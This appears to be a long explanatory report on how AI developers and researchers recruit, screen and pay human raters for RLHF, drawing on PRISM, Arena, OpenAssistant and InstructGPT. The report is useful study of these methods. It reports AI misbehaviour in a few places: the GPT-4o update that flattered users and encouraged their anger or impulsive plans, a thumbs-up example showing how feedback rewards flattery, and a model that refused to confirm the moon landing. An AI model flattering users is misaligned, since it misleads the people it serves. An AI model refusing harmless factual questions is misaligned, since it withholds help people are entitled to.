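| GPT (OpenAI) | Channels, headcount, screening and demographics for InstructGPT, and nothing for GPT-4 or later |
| Claude (Anthropic) | Channels and demographics for the 2022 research, and for Claude 3 and 4 only that outside platforms manage the workers |
| Gemini (Google) | That "certain" projects consider diversity of gender presentation, age and ethnicity, but not which projects |
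| Llama (Meta) | Tests for people who wrote example answers for Llama 2, but no headcount or demographics |
| Gemma (Google) | Nothing |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Nothing |

Most of the detail dates from 2022 and 2023. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 but did not report how many people made them. Meta described a careful screening process, but Chalkidis could not establish whether this applied to the raters who compared answers. Only Anthropic had published its preference data.

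One researcher did the survey, which covers documents up to September 2025. It can't show what the companies do in private, and a developer that publishes nothing may still recruit with care. Outsiders can't easily learn about recruitment from the workers either. The workers often don't know which developer they are working for, and their contracts forbid them to tell anyone if they find out. Under one Mercor agreement, they may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models.

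NVIDIA's account of HelpSteer3-Preference shows that a company can name its vendors, entry requirements and filtering rules and still do business with them. A reader of any developer's account could ask:

- Does the description cover the people who trained this model, or those who worked on an earlier one or only wrote example answers?
- How many people took part, and what share of the work did the busiest tenth do?
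- Which vendors found them, in which countries, and what did the workers earn per hour once waiting time is included?
- What did recruits have to pass, and did the test reward knowledge, fluent speech or agreement with the researchers?
- Did raters give their own opinion or apply a standard, and who wrote that standard?
- If the developer used rubrics, who set the weights, and which model applied them?
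- What happened to the comparisons on which raters disagreed?
- How did the developer check that the judgments came from people and not from a chatbot?

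## Recruiting a panel to represent a population

Data vendors choose experts for their knowledge, but for questions of values, such as whether to risk the household's savings on a brother's shop, a developer may want raters who resemble the people the model will advise. The usual way to find them is through a panel. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compared people's judgments with those of language models, used a typical panel of people who had signed up to take online surveys. The researchers surveyed about 500 of them per task, in the US or Germany, and matched each sample to the country's population on traits such as age and gender.

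### How to build a panel

Suppose the budgeting assistant is for a country where 35% of adults are over 55. The developer first has to choose which population the panel should represent. "All adults" and "adults who already use chatbots" are both reasonable choices, but the second group is probably younger, so one panel can't represent both.

The developer then needs a supplier that can reach those people. Suppliers such as Prolific, YouGov and Dynata differ in the countries they cover and in what they know about their members. A supplier can fill quotas only for traits it has on record.

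A quota reserves a share of the places for a group. On a panel of 300, a 35% quota for people over 55 reserves 105 places, and once those are full the supplier turns away anyone else of that age. Separate quotas for each trait don't control how the traits combine, so a panel could be half women and 35% over 55 without including any women over 55. The developer can set a quota for every combination, but the groups soon become tiny as it adds traits.

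Proportional quotas also give small groups few places on the panel. A group that makes up 4% of the population gets only 12 of the 300 places. Petrova and colleagues, whose ranking of 28 models shifted most with age, avoided this by collecting similar amounts of data from 22 groups in the US and the UK, each defined by age, ethnicity or politics. Every group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. People could take part once for each group they belonged to, so a Hispanic Democrat aged 18 to 34 could take part three times. The combined data didn't match the population of either country, so the researchers had to reweight them to census figures to get an overall ranking.

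If a model serves several countries, the developer should recruit in each one separately. Otherwise raters from the countries with the most active members fill the places first.

Finally, the developer asks each rater about their background and attitudes, and stores a code for that person with every rating. The code lets researchers compare groups' choices or call the same people back, which the anonymous surveys at Anthropic and OpenAI did not allow. It also makes raters easier to identify, especially if only one or two come from a small country.

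### Why a quota sample isn't a random sample

In a random sample, every member of the population has a known probability of selection, so statisticians can calculate how far off the result is likely to be. They can't do this for an opt-in panel, because most people never registered and have no chance of taking part, and places tend to go to the members who check most often for new studies.

Suppose 70% of the country's over-55s prefer answer A to a question about savings, but only 40% of those who take online surveys do, perhaps because they are more used to managing money online. The panel meets its quota of 105 people over 55, and about 42 of them choose A. In a random sample of 105 people over 55, about 74 would choose A, and the number would rarely be off by more than nine or ten. Making the panel ten times larger wouldn't help, because the new members would also be people who take online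 surveys. The quota corrects the panel's age mix but not the difference between older people who join panels and those who don't.

Careful fieldwork can reduce the problem. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) describes its 500 US residents, supplied by Dynata, as a non-probability, opt-in sample. The researchers set soft quotas that kept fast-responding groups from filling the survey and gave harder-to-reach groups more time. They also removed people who rushed or gave the same answer throughout. Such fieldwork helps include the slower members of a panel, but not people who never joined it.

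### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023. Participants first described their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each participant to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message. Participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded the rating as a score from 1 to 100 that they could not see. They then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest.

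The result was 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated answers, each linked by a code to the participant's profile. (The codes also let Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, bring back 530 of the same people two years later.)

About 100,000 Prolific members were eligible, meaning they were fluent in English and lived in their country of birth. Roughly 70% were in the US or the UK, and all the eligible members in Africa were in South Africa. Kirk and colleagues therefore set up 33 separate studies, nearly all of them for a single country, and allocated places so that each world region would have a similar number of participants. As a result, an eligible member's chance of taking part depended heavily on where they lived. About one in five took part in New Zealand (77 of 389), compared with about one in 470 in Portugal (7 of 3,284). This is a sensible way to hear from more regions, but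 it means the 1,500 participants as a whole don't represent any population.

Only the UK and US samples were meant to be representative. Prolific offered samples matched to simplified census figures on age, gender and ethnicity, with at least 300 people per country. Two cyberattacks interrupted some participants, and Prolific gave their places to others before they returned to finish, so the final samples had 386 people in the US and 341 in the UK. Prolific also reassigns places that fill too slowly, such as those for people over 65.

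The researchers compared the samples with the census by combinations of traits and found gaps. The US sample had too many white and middle-aged people. They tried to draw a better-matched group of 300 from each sample, but the data contained no Asian women aged 45 to 54, for example, and some combinations called for less than one person. They ended up with 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US. These groups were closer to the census, but some combinations were still off by about seven percentage points, and the UK group had too few people over 65.

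*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) shows how quickly a panel shrinks as quotas are added. Its researchers wanted a group of PRISM participants that matched US adults on seven traits, including religion, education and marital status. They allowed each share to be off by up to a tenth of its value, and the largest group they could form had 145 people. This group met the quotas even though some of its members lived outside the US.

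Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM as a whole is skewed toward white, Western and educated people. About 65% of participants were white, 59% had a degree and 59% were native English speakers. The 75 countries in the dataset's description are where participants were born, and 23 of them have only one participant. Participants lived in 38 countries. Nine participants were born in India and four in China, but none lived in either country.

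### How the raters changed the ranking

Kirk and colleagues first checked whether different people talk to models about different things, and found that to some extent they do. Older participants asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people talked more about gender, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region. The choice of panel therefore affects both which prompts a model trains on and which answers raters prefer.

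The models' ranking also depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US participants than overall. A small Llama model from Meta fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is chance, because the ranking was noisy even for random groups of 100 people, and only about 60 participants were born in Asia. The regional labels are also broader than the samples, since most participants from Africa were South African.

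Conversation topics explain some of the remaining differences. One small open model, Zephyr, did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the opposite. But participants also differed in what they preferred when they asked the same question. For instance, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists, or something very close to it.

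### Letting some people choose for everyone

Kirk and colleagues then tested what happens when a few people choose the model that everyone has to use. They drew a group from the US sample and picked the model with the highest average rating in that group. Some groups were 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn at random from the whole sample, and others were 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over. They then checked how the whole sample had rated the chosen model, and how people who weren't men, people who weren't white and people under 45 had each rated it. They repeated this many times to see how well each way of choosing a group tended to work.

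Smaller groups more often chose a model that the population liked less. Participants had rated 14 of the 21 models on average, so in a group of ten, only about seven people had rated each model, and one or two enthusiasts could decide the winner.

Groups of 100 men also chose worse models for the US sample as a whole than representative groups of 100 did. For any minimum acceptable average rating, the men were at least as likely as the representative groups to pick a model that fell below it. More generally, people tended to be worse off when the group choosing the model left them out.

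White-only groups seemed to do at least as well as representative groups on the average rating of the whole population, but people who weren't white were worse off. To see how both can be true, suppose 80% of a population is white and gives model X an average of 70 and model Y 68, while everyone else gives X 50 and Y 56. X has the higher overall average, 66 to 65.6, although the minority rates it six points lower than Y. A developer who looked only at the overall average would conclude that the white-only group had worked well.

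No model came close to pleasing everyone. The most popular model in the US won 45% of the time when its answer was shown, usually alongside three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

Repeating the experiment with the UK sample gave similar results. So did counting only which model people chose, which avoids relying on scores that people may use differently. The groups may still differ in ways that nobody recorded, and some may have picked a different model because they talked about different topics. The experiment also covered only choices among finished models. Training a new model on each group's ratings would more directly test how recruitment affects RLHF.

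### When the answers are too alike

Even a representative panel can't reveal a preference that none of the answers reflects. If all four answers to the loan question advise the user to protect the household's savings, a rater who would put the brother first has no way to show it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from a project led by Meta, found that this problem is common.

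The researchers used two dimensions from the World Values Survey, one running from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the US also on race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts and chose among four answers to each. Two answers took opposite sides on a question of values, one was balanced and one was a Llama model's default answer.

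On these prompts, people within each country differed a great deal, and the two dimensions explained little of the difference between countries. A developer could therefore recruit in many countries and still miss much of the disagreement within each one.

Then 21 models answered the same prompts in their own words, and an AI judge rated the values in their answers. In English, it rated almost all the models as secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. That figure may exaggerate the gap, because each person's position on a dimension came from only about seven choices, so some of the spread among people is probably chance. A second result doesn't have this weakness. When a model wrote four answers to a prompt, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time.

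Developers normally generate each answer independently, so the kind of answer a model is most likely to give keeps coming up. Zhang and colleagues instead prompted one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", which made repetition less likely. This method, which they call negatively correlated sampling, raised the two figures from 15% to 60% and from 30% to 53%.

To see whether this affects what a model learns, they had an AI judge act as a rater who always picks the answer closer to one value, such as tradition, and fine-tuned models on its choices. All the answers responded to PRISM's opening prompts. When the judge chose between PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value hardly more than before. When it chose between varied answers from a single model, they expressed the value more than their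 original versions did about 70 to 90% of the time. The same judge made the choices in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. Standard training on PRISM's data could therefore hardly have taught a model these values, however well Kirk and colleagues had recruited their raters.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. YouGov's participants only had to read and click, but the raters for this dataset had to complete ten training tasks first, wrote their own prompts and often explained their choices. Recruiting a balanced group was much harder. The researchers gave a vendor targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education, based where possible on the people who use generative AI in each country. The vendor could usually invite the right mix of people, but not all of them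 did the work.

In India, 69% of the raters were men and only 4% were 55 or older. Many older raters struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Education was the hardest trait to balance. In France, about half the raters had at least started a graduate degree, and fewer than 7% had stopped at secondary school. French and Italian official statistics include little or no data on ethnicity, so the researchers used immigration or citizenship status instead.

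A second round of recruitment aimed at underrepresented groups did not fully correct the skew. The researchers then selected 2,215 raters who roughly matched their targets for age, gender and ethnicity. They had to drop the target for education, and they warn against treating this subset as fully representative.

### Asking for principles

A panel can also write rules for a model. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, asked 1,002 US adults to help write the list of principles used in constitutional AI. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited a sample that was representative in age, gender, income and geography. The researchers couldn't include race because they relied on the company's demographic tools.

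The researchers also admitted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a trial without this condition had produced poor data. They expected this to introduce little bias, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But by that figure, the condition may have excluded a large minority, probably including many older and less educated people whom the model would still affect.

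Participants used a version of Polis, an online tool in which people vote on short statements and can add their own. They had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything that training on principles couldn't achieve, such as a rule that the AI should report crimes.

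To choose among them, the researchers sorted participants by their votes into two groups with different opinions, and gave each statement a score:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

Suppose group 1 has 65% of the participants. If 95% of group 1 and 50% of group 2 agree with a statement, 79% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.48. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. Only the second statement would pass the cutoff of 0.723. The researchers had no principled reason for that cutoff; they took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution.

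*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with law, notes that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects a group whose members vote alike on many statements, but it does little for a small minority, such as people with a particular disability, whose members are spread across both groups.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

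The two models did equally well on math and language tests, and human raters saw little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. It also explained that the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. But its answers to opinion polls were two to three percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which the public's principles about impartiality may have encouraged.

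The panel also influenced only part of the training. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human comparisons, so ordinary raters' preferences still shaped the model whose rules the public had helped write.

### Principles or comparisons

Written principles are easier to inspect than comparisons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* contrasts them with the "opaque choices by crowdworkers" behind RLHF, because anyone can read a principle and argue about it. Collecting principles also takes less of each person's time, and one principle can apply to many prompts.

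However, people can agree on a principle and disagree about what it requires. Almost everyone might accept that an assistant should be honest and kind, but they might not agree on how bluntly it should tell someone that their brother's shop is going to fail. Huang and colleagues found little polarization in the votes and saw this as a sign of common ground. But the statements were general, and the researchers acknowledge that people may apply them differently. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

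PRISM participants did both tasks, so the two can be compared. Before the conversations, they rated how important it was for a model to be factual, creative, safe and so on. Afterward, they rated how well their favorite model had done on the same qualities and how much each quality had mattered to their choice. These later ratings correlated only weakly with their earlier ones. The topics and the models available may explain some of this, but a developer shouldn't assume that people's stated principles predict their choices.

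Comparisons show how people weigh one quality against another in a particular case, as long as the answers differ in those qualities. For the budgeting assistant, a developer could first ask the panel for principles, then have the same people compare answers that those principles would rank differently.

### Costs and limits

| Panel | Supplier | People | Matched or balanced on | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
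| PRISM (Kirk and colleagues) | Prolific | 1,500 | Age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US; gender in most other countries | £9 |
| Model rankings (Petrova and colleagues) | Prolific | 23,404 | Age, ethnicity and politics | £9 |
| Values survey (Zhang and colleagues) | YouGov | 15,000 | Age, gender, education and region, plus race in the US | Not reported |
| Community Alignment (Zhang and colleagues) | Unnamed vendor | 3,603 | Age, gender and ethnicity, for a subset of 2,215 | $28–90 |
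| Public constitution (Huang and colleagues) | PureSpectrum | 1,002 | Age, gender, income and geography | Not reported |

A panel doesn't have to be expensive. Kirk and colleagues put the cost of recruiting PRISM's participants at about £14,850, or roughly 55 pence for each message whose answers a participant rated. That is less than the dollar or more that Lambert estimates for a single human comparison, although it excludes the researchers' months of work. PRISM paid participants £9 an hour, which was below the UK minimum wage for most adults at the time, so the work mainly suits people who have spare time or few better options.

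Language requirements narrow most of these panels. PRISM required fluent English, and 99% of its text is in English. Two-thirds of the comparisons in Community Alignment are in other languages, but its raters needed some English because the instructions were in English and the vendor's staff checked the explanations in English. A French speaker who knew no English could have answered the YouGov survey that led to the dataset, but could not have worked as a rater for it.

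All of these panels also miss people who are rarely online and overrepresent people who take surveys regularly. Regular survey-takers may know more about chatbots than the public does. In PRISM, 78% of participants had already used a language model directly by the end of 2023, and a few said they had come across one in earlier Prolific studies. Some panelists may also use a chatbot to do the work, as many workers on Mechanical Turk did, though a manual check of 100 PRISM texts found none that looked AI-written.

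The researchers also decide what to ask the panel. Huang and colleagues started the voting with 21 statements, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution. They doubt that this made much difference, because participants added so many more. In Community Alignment, raters could bring up politics or religion in prompts they wrote themselves. The researchers also used preset prompts so that they could compare many people's answers to the same question. But they told the model that wrote these prompts to avoid politics, health and human rights, so the dataset contains far less evidence of how people disagree on those subjects.

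## Volunteers and product users as raters

A developer can open a website, or add a button to its product, and collect whatever ratings come in, without having to find panel members, fit them into quotas or pay them. This is cheap and can reach far more people than a panel, but the raters choose themselves, and the developer often knows almost nothing about them.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

OpenAssistant recruited unpaid volunteers to build a public training dataset for chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced most of the dataset's 161,443 messages in 35 languages and added 461,292 quality ratings.

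The volunteers wrote prompts, replied to them in the role of the assistant, labeled messages for spam and quality, and ranked competing replies. They could choose their tasks, and so many wanted to write opening prompts that the organizers had to use a lottery to decide which prompts to continue. Of the 66,497 conversations in the dataset, 52,159 consist of a single prompt still waiting in the lottery, and 10,968 are complete.

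The organizers awarded more points for writing a reply than for writing a prompt, to steer people toward the harder work. The points counted toward daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. Volunteers earned many of the points for a reply only later, if others ranked it highly, and could lose points if others voted it down. This gave anyone who wanted to climb the leaderboards a reason to write what the other volunteers liked.

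Moderators also had a "Trollboard", which listed the people with the most reports, negative labels and downvotes. It helped a few moderators watch thousands of volunteers, though someone with sincere but unpopular opinions might have ended up on it. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a person had written.

Under the guidelines, volunteers were to rank replies by a common standard, ignoring their own beliefs and the replies' length. For example, they were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance above a wrong one. In principle, this should have limited the influence of the volunteers' backgrounds.

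The volunteers' backgrounds seem to have been very similar in some ways. In a survey, 89.1% of respondents were male, and the median age was 26. But the organizers announced the survey on the project's Discord server, and only 270 people answered, about 2% of the volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues point out that active contributors were more likely to respond. The survey is therefore a poor guide to all 13,500 volunteers, but it may be a better guide to the small number of "power users" who contributed a large part of the dataset.

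Publicity also affected who took part. English and Spanish dominate the dataset, and Kilcher and colleagues attribute the large amount of Spanish to promotion by prominent people in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community. A few people with large audiences can change who volunteers for a project without anyone planning it.

Of two OpenAssistant models based on the same size of Llama, the one trained with RLHF scored higher on a chat ranking (1,068 against 979) but lower on a programming test (0.15 against 0.20). Kilcher and colleagues suspect that the results were mixed partly because the volunteers had ranked replies written by people, whereas a reward model has to score replies written by a model. The results don't show whether different volunteers would have produced a better model.

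### Arena's voters

Arena, the public site where visitors compare two unnamed models, began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors write their own prompts and can vote for one model, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't choose a model for its brand.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024. An automated analysis sorted their prompts into 600 topics, from poetry to databases, and the largest topic made up only about 1% of the total. The users may have been less varied than their prompts. About 77% of the conversations were in English, and Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly "LLM hobbyists and researchers", though they did not survey them.

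*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed public records of 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024, which identify voters only by a scrambled network address. People in the same office may therefore be counted as one voter, and someone who votes at home and at work may be counted as two. The most active 1% of addresses cast 22% of the votes. This is much less concentrated than in Anthropic's project, but nobody knows who the heavy voters are.

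Arena (2026) reports that the site has since grown to more than 10 million monthly users and has collected 82 million votes from 700 million conversations, or about one vote per eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations probably didn't call for a vote, but people still select themselves twice, first by visiting the site and then by voting.

### How developers used the votes

Arena's leaderboard matters to developers, so they have a reason to build models that its visitors like. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4. Developers could test many variants and publish only the best score. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had received 29.7% between them. Several of the researchers work for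 Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

Arena's operators replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. They also put the share of open models at 40.9%. Singh and colleagues' total is similar, at 38.6%, once it includes the 8.9% they count separately for fully open-source models.

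The dispute over private testing is more important. If a developer tests many equally good variants, luck will inflate the highest score. The operators estimate this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. On Arena's scale, that is equivalent to winning 51.6% of contests instead of 50%, and the advantage shrinks as new votes come in. The operators also promised to mark scores as provisional after heavy private testing.

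This answers the complaint about luck, but a variant can also have qualities that visitors really do like, and that advantage doesn't fade. The operators consider this a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. However, that model is the best by the taste of Arena's visitors, so a developer that picks one of 27 variants by their votes is letting them shape the product, even if it never trains a reward model on those votes.

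Meta's high-scoring Llama 4 entry on Arena was a version customized for human preference. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mark Zuckerberg later said that the version Meta released had no such tuning and ranked lower.

Developers can also train on the data directly. Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, and its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators objected that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment shows that training on Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but not how much it would raise a model's score with Arena's visitors.

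*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena earns $100 million a year, at its current rate, by selling developers detailed analyses based on its users' votes. In its own announcement, the company, then called LMArena (2026), names OpenAI, Google and xAI as developers that use its evaluations to improve their models. Arena has also used millions of votes to train a reward model that ranks new models in under an hour, before enough people have voted. In return for voting, visitors get free access to leading models but no pay.

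### Thumbs and paired answers

Product users can usually click a thumbs up or thumbs down under an answer, and are sometimes asked to choose the better of two answers. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reproduce a request of the second kind from ChatGPT and presume that OpenAI uses the users' choices to train a reward model.

When users choose between two answers, they make an ordinary preference comparison. A thumbs up or thumbs down rates only one answer, so it doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry formula directly. One solution is to train a model to predict the probability that an answer gets a thumbs up, and use that as the score.

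Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can mislead a developer because few users click them. Suppose 1,000 users read a plain answer, another 1,000 read a flattering one, and 700 in each group are satisfied. Flattery pleases people enough that 10% of the satisfied users click thumbs up, compared with 2% for the plain answer. In both groups, 2% of the dissatisfied users click thumbs down. The plain answer gets 14 thumbs up and 6 down, so 70% of its feedback is positive. The flattering answer gets 70 up and 6 down, or 92% positive. A model trained on these clicks would learn to flatter, even though both answers satisfied the same number of people.

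If everyone had responded, the two answers would have tied. A full response rate would correct for who responds, but users would still judge within seconds, before they know how the advice turns out. Someone who asks about borrowing money to save a brother's shop may be delighted to read that the plan is generous and sound, then regret it a year later. An immediate rating would miss that regret.

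Chiang and colleagues compared the quick judgments of Arena's visitors with more careful ones. They asked graduate students to judge a sample of Arena's comparisons again, checking facts with a search engine and spending three to five minutes on each. Between GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo 76% of the time, while two students preferred it 83% and 89% of the time. Chiang and colleagues think the gap arose mostly because visitors made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The students may also have had different tastes, so the extra time might not explain the whole gap.

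Quick verdicts also reflect style. When LMArena adjusted its ranking for the length and formatting of answers, the order of the models changed. Voters' standards can change over time too. Chen and colleagues followed 14 pairs of unchanged models that visitors had judged often in both 2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. People who kept voting became harsher, and newcomers in 2024 were harsher from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023.

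In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. The meaning of a choice between two answers therefore seems to change less over time than the meaning of a judgment about whether an answer is good enough. Chen and colleagues didn't study thumbs ratings, but a thumbs down is a judgment that an answer isn't good enough, so a developer that pools several years of them may be mixing different standards.

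### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, and encourage their anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days later.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked good alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The user ratings probably added to the flattery, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a test of the update with only the ratings removed, so we can't tell how much of the flattery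 came from user feedback.

The episode is better evidence of how user feedback affects testing. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new model to a small share of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between paired answers and how they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like the model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and launched the update based on the users' reaction.

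OpenAI thus used user feedback both to train the model and to test it. If people reward flattery when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they will probably reward it again when they try the finished model, so the test was unlikely to catch the problem. A more representative group of users might also have missed it, unless OpenAI had asked them different questions or waited longer. OpenAI admitted in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

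### Are users the most legitimate raters?

LMArena told its visitors that their preferences had "already changed how models are trained" and that everyone should be able to contribute. There are good reasons to have users rate models. They are the people the model serves, they know why they are asking, and no developer screens them for agreement with its researchers.

This makes users the best judges of whether an answer did what they wanted, but those who vote don't necessarily speak for the rest. On Arena, a visitor who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of one who votes once, though nobody chose the heavy voters to represent the others. Their judgments may not always differ from other voters'. When Chen and colleagues left out the most active 1%, verdicts still grew harsher at almost the same rate. But they checked only one trend, and researchers can't do the same for age, gender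 or income without knowing who the voters are.

Raters' occupations may also affect their preferences. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 100,000 comparisons on a platform run by their employer, Scale AI, and found that people's professions strongly affected which models they preferred. Arena publishes rankings by occupation, but it sorts prompts by subject, not by the user's job, so a student's question about contract law counts the same as a lawyer's.

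User feedback also leaves out people who are affected by a model but don't use it. It loses people who disliked a chatbot and stopped using it, so a developer that trains on feedback may keep adapting the model to those who stayed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update, and OpenAI acknowledged that one default personality could not suit them all. It planned to let users choose among several, which would at least make each user less dependent on other people's feedback.

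A developer with user accounts could choose users at random, including those who rarely log in, instead of waiting for users to click a rating. It could ask each the same number of questions, then ask a few months later whether the advice had helped. OpenAI said after the update that it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily, which would require something like this.

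## Screening and training recruits

Paid raters usually have to pass a test before they start, and many are then trained, whereas anyone can vote on Arena without showing that they have read either answer. Testing and training come after recruitment, but they can change the makeup of a rater pool as much as the recruitment channel does.

### InstructGPT's four criteria

OpenAI tested candidates for the InstructGPT team in four ways.

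| Criterion | How the researchers measured it | Soft cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting sensitive content | Candidates flagged text that could provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text, and the researchers compared the flags with their own | 75% agreement |
| Ranking answers | Candidates ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own | 75% agreement |
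| Writing answers | Candidates answered a few delicate prompts, and the researchers graded each answer from 1 to 7 | Average of 6 |
| Knowing different groups | Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech | None |

Ouyang and colleagues made the final choice subjectively from anonymized results, using the cutoffs as a guide. They didn't say how many candidates took the test, so outsiders can't tell how selective it was.

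The first three criteria reward candidates who judge as the researchers do. The fourth was meant to produce a team that could recognize sensitive content in many areas, but it relies on what candidates say about themselves. It can also conflict with the first. Suppose a candidate from the Philippines flags a joke about a family's debts that the researchers consider harmless. The flag counts as a disagreement, even if the candidate is right about how Filipino readers would take the joke.

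The test doesn't seem to have made the team unusually consistent. Its members agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a second group that OpenAI hired from the same suppliers without testing. The unscreened raters weren't necessarily better, because the two groups may have judged different answers, and a shared habit such as favoring long answers would also raise agreement.

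### Hiring by demographic traits

Ouyang and colleagues couldn't hire contractors by demographic criteria "for legal reasons", so they asked candidates which groups they knew. They didn't name a law. In the US, whether a developer can legally select raters by a demographic trait depends on the trait and on how the developer hires them.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer with a quota does this when it turns applicants away because the places for their group are full, even if the quota is meant to include people. But Title VII protects employees, not independent contractors. HR Dive, an employment news site, reports that a surgeon lost a discrimination case against a hospital because she wasn't its employee. The court considered, among other things, how much control the hospital had over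 her work. By that standard, a rater who works full-time for one developer under detailed instructions might count as an employee, whatever the contract says.

Genuine contractors have some protection too. *From Employment to Contract* (Tarantolo, 2006) points to Section 1981, a law from just after the Civil War that forbids racial discrimination in making and enforcing contracts. Courts have applied it to private companies and to independent contractors. It covers race and ethnicity but not sex or age. Hiring through a vendor doesn't necessarily exempt a company from discrimination law. Under EEOC guidance, neither staffing firms nor their clients may discriminate against the workers the firms assign.

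OpenAI's statement therefore seems right about racial and ethnic quotas for raters in the US. Federal law is less strict about the sex or age of genuine contractors, though state and local laws may be stricter. These federal laws mostly don't protect foreigners working abroad, who probably included some of InstructGPT's raters, but their own countries' laws may.

Researchers can fill a panel such as PRISM by age, gender and ethnicity because study participants aren't normally employees, so Title VII doesn't usually apply. Section 1981 is harder to rule out, because a participant who accepts payment under a platform's terms may well have made a contract. Ethnic quotas are nevertheless routine in survey research, which aims to measure what a population thinks rather than to give out jobs.

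This distinction is less clear when participants do a contractor's work. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model that supports its answers with quotations. Its raters were "research participants" on a crowdsourcing platform, but the researchers repeatedly called back the ones they had selected and collected all the training data from them. A developer that wanted to fill such a group by ethnic quota could not safely assume the quota was legal just because it called the group a panel.

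### Training raters or trusting them

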